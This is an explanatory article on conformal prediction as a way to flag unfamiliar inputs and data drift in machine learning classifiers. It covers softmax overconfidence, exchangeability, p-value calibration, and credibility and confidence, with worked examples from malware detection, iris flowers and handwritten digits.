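# Conformal prediction for detecting out-of-distribution and drifting inputs

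## Why a model needs to know when an input is unfamiliar

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that measure how well a new example fits with past ones. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the methods in the late 1990s to attach reliable error rates to the predictions of machine learning models. Researchers have since also used them to flag when a model receives inputs unlike the ones it learned from.

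Such alarms are useful because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label an airplane "cat" or "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and point out that the wrong label may come with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. This can happen because the model was trained only to tell cats from dogs, not to tell either from anything else.

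Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so a confident error often goes into use without anyone noticing it.

### Why class probabilities mislead

The obvious remedy is to check how confident the classifier is, and to distrust it when confidence is low. Most neural classifiers do supply a number for this. Their last step is the softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

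$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

People read $p_k$ as the probability of class $k$. That may be roughly right on familiar inputs, but it can mislead on unfamiliar ones because the numbers must add up to 1 even when no class fits. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets a raw score of 10 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". The softmax gives "cat" about 98%. A photograph of a cactus might get −6 and −10, because the network detected little trace of either animal. The softmax again gives "cat" about 98%, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on how low they both are.

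Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, points out that when an input belongs to neither class in a two-class problem, a probability near 0 for one class pushes the other towards 1. The probabilities can also understate the evidence for a class. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. The softmax output is 50% for each, which looks like doubt, although the network may have found strong evidence of both animals.

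*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a very common type of neural network gives high-confidence predictions almost everywhere far from its training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers published between 2016 and 2024.

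Softmax outputs still carry some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which is far too high if taken at face value. But a randomly chosen, correctly classified digit received higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. A confidence of 91% is therefore much more informative when compared with the confidence that familiar inputs usually get.

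How well this works depends on the inputs. The same two researchers trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, then tested it on text from weblogs. The comparison was right only 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Li and colleagues tested 14 newer image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. They argue that confidence measures doubt about which known label fits, not doubt about whether any of them does. A model can have low confidence on a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and high confidence on an unfamiliar one because it closely resembles a known category.

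In one experiment, Jordaney trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and then gave it samples from an eighth, called Tracur. The classifier assigned all 509 samples to known families, 358 of them to a family called Vundo, and some of the probabilities exceeded 0.5. Jordaney then ranked the same probabilities against those of known members of each family, and the Tracur samples came close to the bottom for every family. A probability of 0.6 for Vundo, for example, indicates a poor fit because real Vundo samples nearly always get a higher one. The experiment tested only one family, and a completely new one, so it provides little evidence about subtler changes. Ranking also can't help if the scores are the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

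### Three ways the data can change

The distribution of a data source describes how probable each possible example is. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input comes from a different distribution than the reference data, which are the past examples used for comparison. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the labels, or the relation between inputs and labels.

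A rare input can still be in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car developed for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the conditions the car's makers planned for. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is within those conditions, but the car's sign detector may never have learned it. The strict definition counts only the Chinese sign as out-of-distribution. The paper extends the term to both, which makes sense for safety engineers because the detector can fail on either.

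Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The literature separates three kinds of shift by which probabilities move.

- **Covariate shift** changes $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, while $P(y \mid x)$, the relation of labels to inputs, stays put. Hodge and colleagues' example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, only darker.
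- **Label shift** changes $P(y)$, how common each class is, while the members of each class look as they did before. This happens when malware goes from a small share of all new apps to a larger one.
- **Concept drift** changes $P(y \mid x)$, so that the same input now calls for a different label. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, describe a new malware family whose recorded features match those of harmless apps. Feature values that used to mean "harmless" now sometimes mean "malicious".

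Real changes tend to mix the three, and Barbero and colleagues warn that it can be extremely hard to work out how much of a classifier's error comes from each. Security researchers customarily call all three concept drift. This broad usage is common in the experimental literature, because much of the work on conformal drift detection deals with malware. Malware authors earn money by evading detection, so they keep changing their programs, and a detector that worked last year becomes less accurate.

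### Exchangeability, false alarms and misses

Judging whether an input is too strange to come from the old source requires some idea of how strange inputs from that source can look. For this, conformal methods rely on the assumption that examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Given any $N$ values, all $N!$ orderings therefore have the same probability (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*).

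The usual assumption in machine learning is that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Such examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption. For example, *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), by Vovk and five colleagues, mentions that shuffling a fixed dataset makes it exchangeable without making the examples independent draws.

Here is what the assumption buys. Take 99 reference examples and one new input, and sort all 100 by strangeness, using any rule that treats them alike. If the 100 are exchangeable, the new input is as likely to land in one place as in any other. Leaving ties aside, it comes out as the strangest of all with a probability of exactly 1 in 100. Nobody needs to know the distribution to work this out, and the rule for measuring strangeness can be a poor one. (It does have to treat all 100 alike. A model that has memorised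 the 99 and never seen the new one breaks that condition.)

Conformal prediction turns the question "is this input unfamiliar?" into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, or default claim, is that the input comes from the same source as the reference data. An input that ranks among the strangest is evidence against that claim. The conformal p-value is the share of examples at least as strange as the new one, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence.

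A test raises a false alarm when it flags an input from the old source, and it misses when it fails to flag an input from anywhere else. A stricter threshold for flagging gives fewer false alarms but more misses. A conformal test's guarantee covers only false alarms.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an example in which harmless online comments are the reference data and toxic comments are the out-of-distribution inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates ran an existing toxicity model on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and chose a threshold that would flag at most 10% of future harmless comments. At that threshold, the model caught 70% of the toxic comments. They could guarantee the 10% limit in advance because it follows from exchangeability, but they had to measure the 70%. A worse toxicity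 model would have caught fewer toxic comments, though the guarantee about false alarms would still have held. Angelopoulos and Bates say that the guarantee of conformal methods in general holds for any score, but whether the result is useful depends on the score chosen.

### From prediction sets to alarms

These ideas began in Moscow, where Vovk studied under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and worked on what makes a finite sequence look random. A very short computer program can pick out a single 1 in a long row of zeros, which makes the 1 atypical. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this idea later became the nonconformity score, which measures how much an example differs from the reference examples. Vovk, Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer described it fully in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic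 Learning in a Random World*. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) credits a 2013 paper by Lei and colleagues with reintroducing the method to statisticians.

Conformal predictors in those years mainly produced prediction sets. A conformal predictor returns a set of labels, instead of a single label, that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses, say 95%. It tries every possible label on the new input and keeps those that make the input fit well enough with past examples.

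Sometimes no label passes, and the prediction set is empty. An empty set is certainly wrong, as Shafer and Vovk remark, provided that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Barbero and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption and list it with exchangeability as a condition for the guarantee. A 95% predictor may be wrong 5% of the time, so an occasional empty set is no cause for concern. But while both conditions hold, an input should very rarely fit no label even at a very lenient setting, so such an input is either bad luck or a reason to doubt the conditions.

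Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it no longer holds when the data shift. The central idea of conformal drift detection is to look for evidence against exchangeability and treat it as evidence of a shift.

The use of conformal prediction to detect unfamiliar inputs is nearly as old as conformal prediction itself. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces such tests back to 2003, when Vovk and colleagues tested exchangeability on examples that arrived one after another. In malware research, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) used conformal comparisons in *Transcend* to judge the decisions of an existing classifier, a procedure they call conformal evaluation. They objected that people usually retrained an ageing model only after its performance had visibly dropped, and they wanted an earlier warning.

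A failure of exchangeability does not prove that the data have shifted, because exchangeability can fail for reasons other than a new source of data. Temperatures on neighbouring days resemble each other, so a weather record is not exchangeable even in a stable climate. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines a more modern difficulty, in which a model keeps adapting while in use and also produces the scores people use to monitor it. An alarm therefore means that the new data do not look like a random continuation of the old, and somebody still has to find out why. The absence of an alarm proves even less, because nothing limits how many shifts go undetected.

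### Two questions to ask

Someone who runs a deployed model may want to know whether an input is unfamiliar, so they can reject the prediction or pass the case to a person. They may also want to know whether the stream of inputs has changed, so they can decide whether to retrain the model. Conformal p-values can be used to answer both questions, but the answers can differ.

A stable source occasionally produces an odd example. Li and colleagues also distinguish such outliers from distribution shift, since an outlier may come from a sparsely populated region of the training distribution. Flagging it can be sensible, but retraining the model because of it would not be.

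The opposite case is a change too slight to show in any single input. Suppose a camera lens slowly gathers dust. If nothing had changed, about 50 of the next 1,000 images should be as strange as the strangest 5% of a large reference set. If 100 are, chance is an unlikely explanation, even though none of those 100 images would be remarkable by itself. Tests for such changes accumulate evidence over time. A monitor that runs all year has many chances to raise a false alarm, so these tests need a different kind of false-alarm guarantee. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews procedures that limit either the probability of ever raising a false alarm or how often false alarms occur. Researchers are still developing such tests, most recently in *Betting on Moments* (2026).

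## How a nonconformity score becomes a p-value

A nonconformity measure is a function $A(B, z)$ that scores how strange an example $z$ is compared with a collection $B$ of other examples. The score is higher the less $z$ resembles them, so it can be used to rank inputs by strangeness. The literature calls $B$ a bag because it has no order and can contain the same item more than once.

### Measuring strangeness

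Shafer and Vovk describe a general way to build such a measure, which is to summarise the bag by a typical example and then measure how far $z$ lies from it. If the examples are numbers, the typical example can be their average or their median, though the two give different measures and possibly different p-values.

Classifiers offer more choices. Barbero and colleagues illustrate several on a toy problem with two classes, among them versions of these three:

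- **Distance to the class centre.** Average the past examples of a class and measure how far the new example lies from that average.
- **Share of neighbours from other classes.** Find the past examples closest to the new one and count how many belong elsewhere. If 3 of a supposed cat's 10 nearest neighbours are dogs, the score is 0.3.
- **One minus the class probability.** If the softmax gives a photograph 98% for "cat", its score as a cat is 0.02.

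Each of these scores applies to an input paired with a label, so the same photograph can be ordinary when labeled "cat" and very strange when labeled "dog". The third score has the softmax's weakness, so the cactus that got 98% for "cat" also scores 0.02 with that label.

A nonconformity measure can also work without labels. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses one-class classifiers, which learn to recognize normal data from normal examples alone.

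*Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) points out that a raw score means little by itself. A distance of 2.2 from the class centre might be typical for one class and extreme for another. Conformal methods therefore use only the order of the scores. Squaring every distance doesn't change the p-values, because it preserves that order.

### Counting the scores

The simplest setting has a model that is already finished and $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training it. These form the calibration set. Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for their scores and $s$ for the score of the new input. The conformal p-value is

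$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores at or above the new one. The 1 on top counts the new input itself, which is always at least as strange as itself.

Suppose nine calibration examples lie at these distances from their class centre: 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1. With $n = 9$, the p-value changes in steps of 0.1.

| Score of the new input | Calibration scores at or above it | p-value |
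|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 320 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two rows show that ranking discards the distance between scores. An input just beyond the strangest calibration example gets the same p-value as one a hundred times farther out, because both rank first.

The p-value therefore cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration examples, it cannot fall below 0.01, however unusual the input. A threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration examples, because with fewer, no input can be flagged.

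### Why the p-value limits false alarms

The guarantee is that if the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, then for any threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

We can prove by counting alone that a test that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less raises a false alarm on at most 5% of familiar inputs.

1. One fixed rule scores all $n+1$ examples, so the scores are exchangeable too. The new input is equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ scores.
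2. Let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. By the formula, $p \le \alpha$ exactly when at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, counting the new one, are at or above the new one.
3. At most $k$ of the $n+1$ examples can be in that position. To see this, take the lowest-scoring example that is. Any other such example scores at least as high, and only $k$ scores at most are that high.
4. The new input is therefore one of them with probability at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

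In the example with nine calibration scores, a threshold of 0.2 gives $k = 2$, so a familiar input triggers a false alarm only if it ranks first or second out of ten. If no two scores are equal, the chance of a false alarm is exactly 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.25 changes nothing, since $k$ is still 2. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) notes that the rank of a new exchangeable observation is uniform. If there are no ties, the p-value of a familiar input is therefore equally likely to be any multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1.

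*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives the same formula from the permutation test, which E. J. G. Pitman formalised in 1937. In this version, the test puts the data in every possible order and calculates how often the last example's score is at least as extreme as it was in the original order. Each example comes last in the same number of orderings, so counting over the $n+1$ scores gives the same proportion as counting over all $(n+1)!$ orderings.

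The guarantee holds on average over the random choice of both the calibration set and the new input, and Bates and colleagues warn that somebody with an unlucky calibration set can see a false alarm rate above $\alpha$. A p-value of 0.3 means that 30% of the examples, counting the new one, look at least as strange as the new one, not that the input has a 30% chance of being familiar.

A large p-value also does not prove that an input belongs. Barbero and colleagues reverse the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the new example does not fit, and they treat a high p-value as disproving this. The arithmetic is the same, but their conclusion is too strong, because a poor nonconformity score gives many unfamiliar inputs high p-values.

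### What the extra 1 does

The 1 in the top and bottom of the formula keeps the p-value from reaching 0. In the example, a familiar input is as likely as any of the nine calibration examples to have the highest score of the ten, so it outranks all nine 10% of the time. Without the 1s, the formula would give the plain share of calibration scores at or above the new one. That share would be 0 for such an input, which would wrongly imply that a familiar input could never score so high.

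If there are no ties, the false-alarm rate without the correction is

$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1}{n + 1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.01, this comes to 2/101, or almost twice the promised 1%. With 10,000 examples it is 1.01%, and nobody would notice. The excess is never more than $1/(n+1)$, so it matters when the calibration set is small or the threshold is strict.

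Statisticians have made the same mistake with permutation tests, which often use a random sample of orderings because there are too many to try them all. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that through the late 20th century people commonly treated the resulting p-value as only an estimate and left out the 1. In 2010 Phipson and Smyth pointed out that omitting it can push the false-alarm rate far above its nominal level.

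Papers on conformal evaluators often omit the 1 as well. Barbero and colleagues, for example, divide the number of scores at or above the new one by the number of past examples, which allows a p-value of 0. For a fixed $n$, omitting the 1 only rescales the p-values, so inputs stay in the same order. If someone tunes the rejection threshold on real data, as is usual with conformal evaluators, both versions can give the same decisions. But without the 1, the threshold is no longer a limit on the false alarm rate.

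### Ties

The formula counts calibration scores that tie with the new input's score as at least as strange, which makes the p-value larger. The guarantee still holds, but the test becomes more conservative than necessary. Ties are common with coarse scores, such as a score based on 5 nearest neighbours that can take only six values.

Shafer and Vovk measured the effect on a classic dataset of iris flowers. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers from two species and compared one flower in each with the other 24. At a threshold of 0.08, a flower's true species should fail the test about 80 times in 1,000. It failed 82 times when the score was the distance from the species average. A score based on nearest neighbours produces many ties because flowers often share the same recorded sepal length, and with that score the true species failed only 41 times.

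A random tie-break removes the slack. Draw a number $\xi$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and count only that fraction of the ties, including the new input's tie with itself:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s\} + \xi\,(1 + \#\{i : s_i = s\})}{n + 1}$$

This is the smoothed p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that under exchangeability it satisfies $P(p \le \alpha) = \alpha$ exactly, with or without ties. It is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is convenient for monitoring a stream of inputs because p-values that stop looking uniform are a warning sign.

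If a new input scores 2.0, tying with one of the nine calibration scores, its ordinary p-value is 0.4 and its smoothed p-value falls between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the random draw. The same input may therefore raise an alarm on one run and pass on the next, which is awkward when a person has to justify the decision. Smoothing also allows p-values below the usual floor of 0.1, because an input that scores higher than all nine gets a random value between 0 and 0.1. For such an input, 0.003 is no stronger evidence than 0.09, since only the random draw differs.

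### A separate yardstick for each class

So far, every new input has been compared with the same calibration scores, which can cause too many false alarms for rare classes. For example, a calibration set might contain 960 harmless apps and 40 malicious ones, and the model might know malware so poorly that the malicious apps have the 40 highest scores. If a new malicious app also scores above all the harmless ones, its p-value is at most 41/1,001, or about 0.04. At a threshold of 0.05, the test flags it even though it is ordinary malware. The test is therefore useless for malware, but the guarantee still holds because only about 1% of harmless apps raise an alarm, which keeps the average over all apps at 5%.

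A label-conditional p-value avoids this by comparing the new input only with calibration examples of one class $y$:

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \#\{i : y_i = y,\ s_i \ge s\}}{n_y + 1}$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of calibration examples in class $y$, and $s$ is the new input's score when paired with label $y$. The proof is the same as before, because exchangeable examples remain exchangeable within a class. Among familiar inputs whose true class is $y$, at most a share $\alpha$ get $p_y \le \alpha$. This result is stronger because the limit now holds for malware and harmless apps separately. The limit also holds under a pure label shift, which changes only how common each class is.

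Calibrating each class separately makes the p-values coarser. The malicious class has 40 calibration examples, so its p-values cannot drop below 1/41, or about 0.024, whereas the pooled calibration set of 1,000 allowed values down to about 0.001. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least about $1/\alpha$ calibration examples per class. A class with only nine examples, which may be all the data there is for a newly discovered malware family, can never produce a p-value under 0.1.

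Splitting by class is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which can form groups from the inputs, the labels or both. For example, the makers of a driving system could keep separate calibration scores for day and night. Each group needs enough examples of its own.

An evaluator doesn't know the true class of a new input, so Barbero and colleagues compare the input with past examples of the class that the classifier predicted. The false-alarm guarantee, however, applies to comparisons with the true class. If the prediction is wrong, the input is compared with examples of the wrong class, and a low p-value is the result the user wants.

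### From p-values to prediction sets

The same p-values produce the prediction sets of the original method. With the new input paired with each label $y$ in turn, the set keeps the labels whose p-value $p_y$ exceeds a chosen error rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\Gamma^{\varepsilon} = \{\, y : p_y > \varepsilon \,\}$$

Under exchangeability, the prediction set $\Gamma^{\varepsilon}$ contains the true label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The set leaves out the true label only if that label's p-value is $\varepsilon$ or less, and the guarantee for p-values bounds the probability of this by $\varepsilon$.

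Shafer and Vovk work through an example with iris flowers. They have 24 flowers with known species, *setosa* or *versicolor*, and a 25th flower with a sepal length of 6.8, the longest in the sample. Their score divides the distance to the nearest flower of the same species by the distance to the nearest flower of the other species. The closest *setosa* has a sepal length of 5.5 and the closest *versicolor* 6.7. If the new flower is labeled *setosa*, it scores 1.3/0.1, or 13. One of the other 24 flowers scores higher, so the p-value is 2/25, or 0.08. If it is labeled *versicolor*, it scores 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077. Seven others score higher, so the p-value is 8/25, or 0.32.

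| $\varepsilon$ | Promised chance of including the true species | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | *setosa*, *versicolor* |
| 0.08 | 92% | *versicolor* |
| 1/3 | 67% | empty |

The flower was a *versicolor*. Its p-value for that species was only 0.32, despite its low score of 0.077, because about two thirds of the flowers shared their exact sepal length with another flower in the sample, and most of those scored 0. The new flower's sepal length matched no other in the sample, so it scored as somewhat unusual for either species.

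### Refitting the model or holding data back

The p-value relies on a scoring rule that treats the calibration examples and the new input alike. Fitting a model on all the past examples and then comparing a new input's score with the scores of those same examples violates this requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the model will probably fit its training data too closely, so new inputs tend to get higher scores even when they come from the same source. In an extreme case, the score is the distance to the nearest training example. Every training example then scores 0, because it is its own nearest neighbour, and practically every new input scores higher than all of them.

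Full conformal prediction, the original method, solves this by letting the new input into the training data as well. For each candidate label, it goes through these steps:

1. Pair the new input with the label and add the pair to the $n$ past examples.
2. Fit the model on all $n+1$.
3. Score all $n+1$ examples with that model and compute the p-value of the new one.

If the model memorises its training data, it now memorises the new input too, so memorisation doesn't favour the other examples. One of the candidate labels is the true one, and with that label the enlarged bag contains only real, exchangeable examples. Shafer and Vovk usually leave each example out of the bag when scoring it, so each is compared with the other $n$. This works equally well because all the examples are still scored by the same rule.

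Their smallest example has no labels and uses an average as its model. In 1900, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber repeatedly drew balls from an urn and recorded how often one of them came up. The first 19 counts ranged from 10 to 22. To test whether the 20th could be 24, we add 24 to the list, which moves the average to 16.9. The number 24 is 7.1 away from the average, and the most distant of the old counts, 10, is 6.9 away. Only one of the 20 numbers is therefore at least as far from the average as 24, so its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If we add 23 instead, the average is 16.85 and 10 is farther from it than 23 is, which raises the p-value to 0.1. Repeating the test for every whole number gives a 95% prediction set of 10 to 23. A textbook method that assumes the counts follow a bell curve gives the same range, and the actual 20th count, 16, falls within it.

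The order of the past examples must not influence the scores. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* defines the measure so that swapping two examples swaps their scores and leaves all others unchanged. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) likewise requires the measure to ignore the order of its reference data, so that the scores stay exchangeable. Neural networks usually learn from examples in sequence, and a different sequence gives a different network, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a random sequence is good enough. The order may change the result of a particular run, as long as it does not change the probabilities of the possible results.

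The drawback of full conformal prediction is that it requires repeated refitting. Testing 1,000 inputs against 10 labels takes at least 10,000 fits, which is infeasible for a large network. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, fits the model only once. It divides the labelled data into a proper training set, used to fit the model, and a calibration set, used only for its scores. Neither the calibration examples nor the new input is used to fit the model, so their scores are exchangeable and the counting proof applies unchanged. The score no longer depends on the bag, and the order of the training examples doesn't matter.

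Splitting the data between training and calibration leaves fewer examples to train the model and makes the p-values coarser. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both purposes, so it makes better use of a small dataset.

The split method compares a new input only with the calibration examples. The new input and those examples have to be exchangeable, but the training set can come from a different source. If a company buys a model trained on American street scenes and calibrates it on German ones, a low p-value is evidence that an image differs from the German scenes, even if it resembles the American ones.

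The calibration set must be strictly separate from the data used to train or choose the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a user who has two trained models, picks the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then calibrates it on the same data. The guarantee no longer holds for the chosen model, because the calibration examples helped to choose it and the new input did not.

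### What depends on the score

The proof doesn't depend on how good the score is, so the limit on false alarms holds for any score. But the score affects power, the probability of flagging an input that comes from a different distribution.

Shafer and Vovk's iris experiments show how much the p-value can depend on the nonconformity measure. For the flower with the long sepal, the p-value as a *versicolor* was 0.32 with the nearest-neighbour score, 0.08 with the distance from the species average, and 1 with a score that depends on whether a flower lies on the wrong side of the gap between the species. All three p-values were valid, although the flower ranged from quite unusual to perfectly typical depending on the measure. The measures also differed in how informative they were. In the 1,000 random samples, the species average produced a 92% prediction set containing only the correct species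 441 times, compared with 164 and 195 times for the other two.

*Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* considers the extreme case of a measure that gives every example the same score. Every p-value is then 1, so the prediction set always contains every possible label. The paper concludes that such sets are useless "but they will never be misleading". With smoothing, the p-value equals the random number $\xi$, which still carries no information about the input.

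That conclusion is fair for prediction sets, since a set containing every label is visibly uninformative. It is less reassuring for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a detector built on a constant score never raises an alarm, and the person watching it can't distinguish it from a working detector that has received no unfamiliar inputs.

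## Credibility and confidence of a single prediction

A prediction set can contain several labels or none, but some decisions require exactly one, such as whether to install or block an app on a phone. For a single chosen label, conformal methods can also report credibility, which measures how well the input fits that label, and confidence, which measures how poorly it fits every other label.

### Two versions of each measure

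Each term has two definitions in the literature, because the label can come from the conformal method itself or from another classifier.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, gave an early definition for conformal predictors, which choose their own label. The predictor computes a p-value for every label and picks the label with the largest one. If $p_{(1)}$ is the largest p-value and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest, then

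$$\text{credibility} = p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - p_{(2)}.$$

A conformal evaluator instead takes a label $\hat{y}$ from an existing classifier and reports

$$\text{credibility} = p_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{y \ne \hat{y}} p_y.$$

Jordaney, Wang and colleagues proposed this version in *Misleading Metrics* under the names "algorithm credibility" and "algorithm confidence". Later papers often drop "algorithm", so "credibility" and "confidence" now refer to both versions.

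Suppose an input has a p-value of 0.32 for class A and 0.08 for class B, like the iris with the long sepal. The evaluator's report depends on which class the classifier chose.

| Classifier's choice | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Class B | 0.08 | 0.68 |

A conformal predictor would always pick class A and report 0.32 and 0.92.

The two versions agree whenever the classifier's label has the largest p-value. Barbero and colleagues say that they are equivalent in practice if the nonconformity measure is reasonable, but a reasonable measure doesn't guarantee that the classifier's label has the largest p-value. For example, a classifier might give an app a 55% probability of being malicious and a 45% probability of being harmless, with one minus the class probability as the score. If real malware nearly always gets a 99% probability of being malicious, while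 one harmless app in ten gets a 45% or lower probability of being harmless, the label-conditional p-value is tiny for "malicious" and about 0.1 for "harmless", so the app fits "harmless" better even though the classifier picks "malicious".

Adding the evaluator's two numbers reveals such disagreements, because

$$\text{credibility} + \text{confidence} = 1 + p_{\hat{y}} - \max_{y \ne \hat{y}} p_y.$$

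The sum is below 1 exactly when some other label fits better than the chosen one. In the example, the sum is 1.24 for class A and 0.76 for class B.

Some papers define "confidence" differently. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes a drift detector called Prom, which computes credibility as an evaluator does but bases confidence only on the size of the prediction set. Confidence is 1 when the set contains exactly one label and falls as the size moves away from one in either direction. With the default settings, an empty set and a set of two labels both get about 0.95, so confidence alone can't show whether an input fits no class or two.

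### The four combinations

Credibility and confidence need different thresholds. A credibility of 0.2 is unremarkable, since many familiar inputs have p-values that small for their own class. But a confidence of 0.8 is rather weak, because another class has a p-value of 0.2 and remains quite plausible. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* suggests trusting a prediction if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least about 5%.

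The p-values in this table are invented to show how each combination arises.

| Credibility | Confidence | p-value of the chosen class | Largest other p-value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.80) | High (0.97) | 0.80 | 0.03 | A familiar input and a clear choice |
| High (0.80) | Low (0.30) | 0.80 | 0.70 | An input typical of more than one class |
| Low (0.02) | High (0.99) | 0.02 | 0.01 | An input unlike every class |
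| Low (0.02) | Low (0.20) | 0.02 | 0.80 | A badly supported choice, since another class fits much better |

An input unlike every class gets the highest confidence in the table because confidence only measures how firmly the p-values rule out the alternatives to the predicted class, and a very strange input has low p-values for every class. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* gives a real example from the US Postal Service's handwritten digits. One image of a 6 had p-values between 0.32% and 1.43% for the ten digits, with the largest for "4". The conformal predictor therefore called it a 4 with a confidence of 98.93%, but the credibility was only 1.43% because the image fitted all ten digits badly, including 4.

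Class probabilities could not have shown that no digit fits this image, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 must include at least one of 10% or more. The ten p-values for this image add up to less than 7%. Each p-value comes from a separate test of one class, so all of them can be low at once, or all high when classes overlap. Rescaling the p-values to add up to 1 would hide the poor fit by raising the value for "4" to about 21%.

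Saunders and colleagues found the same pattern in errors. They trained a conformal predictor to separate the digit 8 from all others, using 500 images of which only 49 were eights, and tested it on 100 more. It made three mistakes, all on eights. Its confidence in these predictions was between 95% and 99%, but their credibility was below 5%. This suggests that low credibility may be a useful warning sign, but the paper reports credibility only for the three errors, so some of the 97 correct predictions may have had low credibility too.

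High credibility with low confidence calls for a different response, because the input looks familiar but it is hard to choose between classes. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons for refusing to predict. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs near the border between classes, and novelty rejection is for inputs in regions with little or no training data. They note that an input can be novel because the distribution has shifted or because the input is rare.

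Low credibility and low confidence can occur together only with an evaluator. A conformal predictor chooses the label with the largest p-value, so if that p-value is 0.02, no other label's can exceed 0.02 and confidence is at least 0.98. Jordaney nevertheless lists this combination for conformal predictors too, as the worst of the four combinations. For an evaluator, it means that the classifier chose a label other than the one with the largest p-value. The classifier may have misclassified a familiar input, or the nonconformity score may be a poor one.

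### When the prediction set becomes empty

One can also read credibility and confidence off the prediction sets. As the error rate $\varepsilon$ rises, each label drops out when $\varepsilon$ reaches the label's p-value, so the sets are nested.

*Hedging predictions in machine learning* illustrates this with a hospital patient who had acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. The p-value was 0.8056 for dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis, and 0.0572 for cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Three more diagnoses had p-values between 0.01 and 0.03, and the remaining four were below 0.01. The prediction set therefore has five diagnoses at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two at 0.05 and only dyspepsia at 0.10. Dyspepsia stays in the set until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.8056, when the set becomes empty. The prediction has a credibility of about 0.81 and a confidence of about 0.94.

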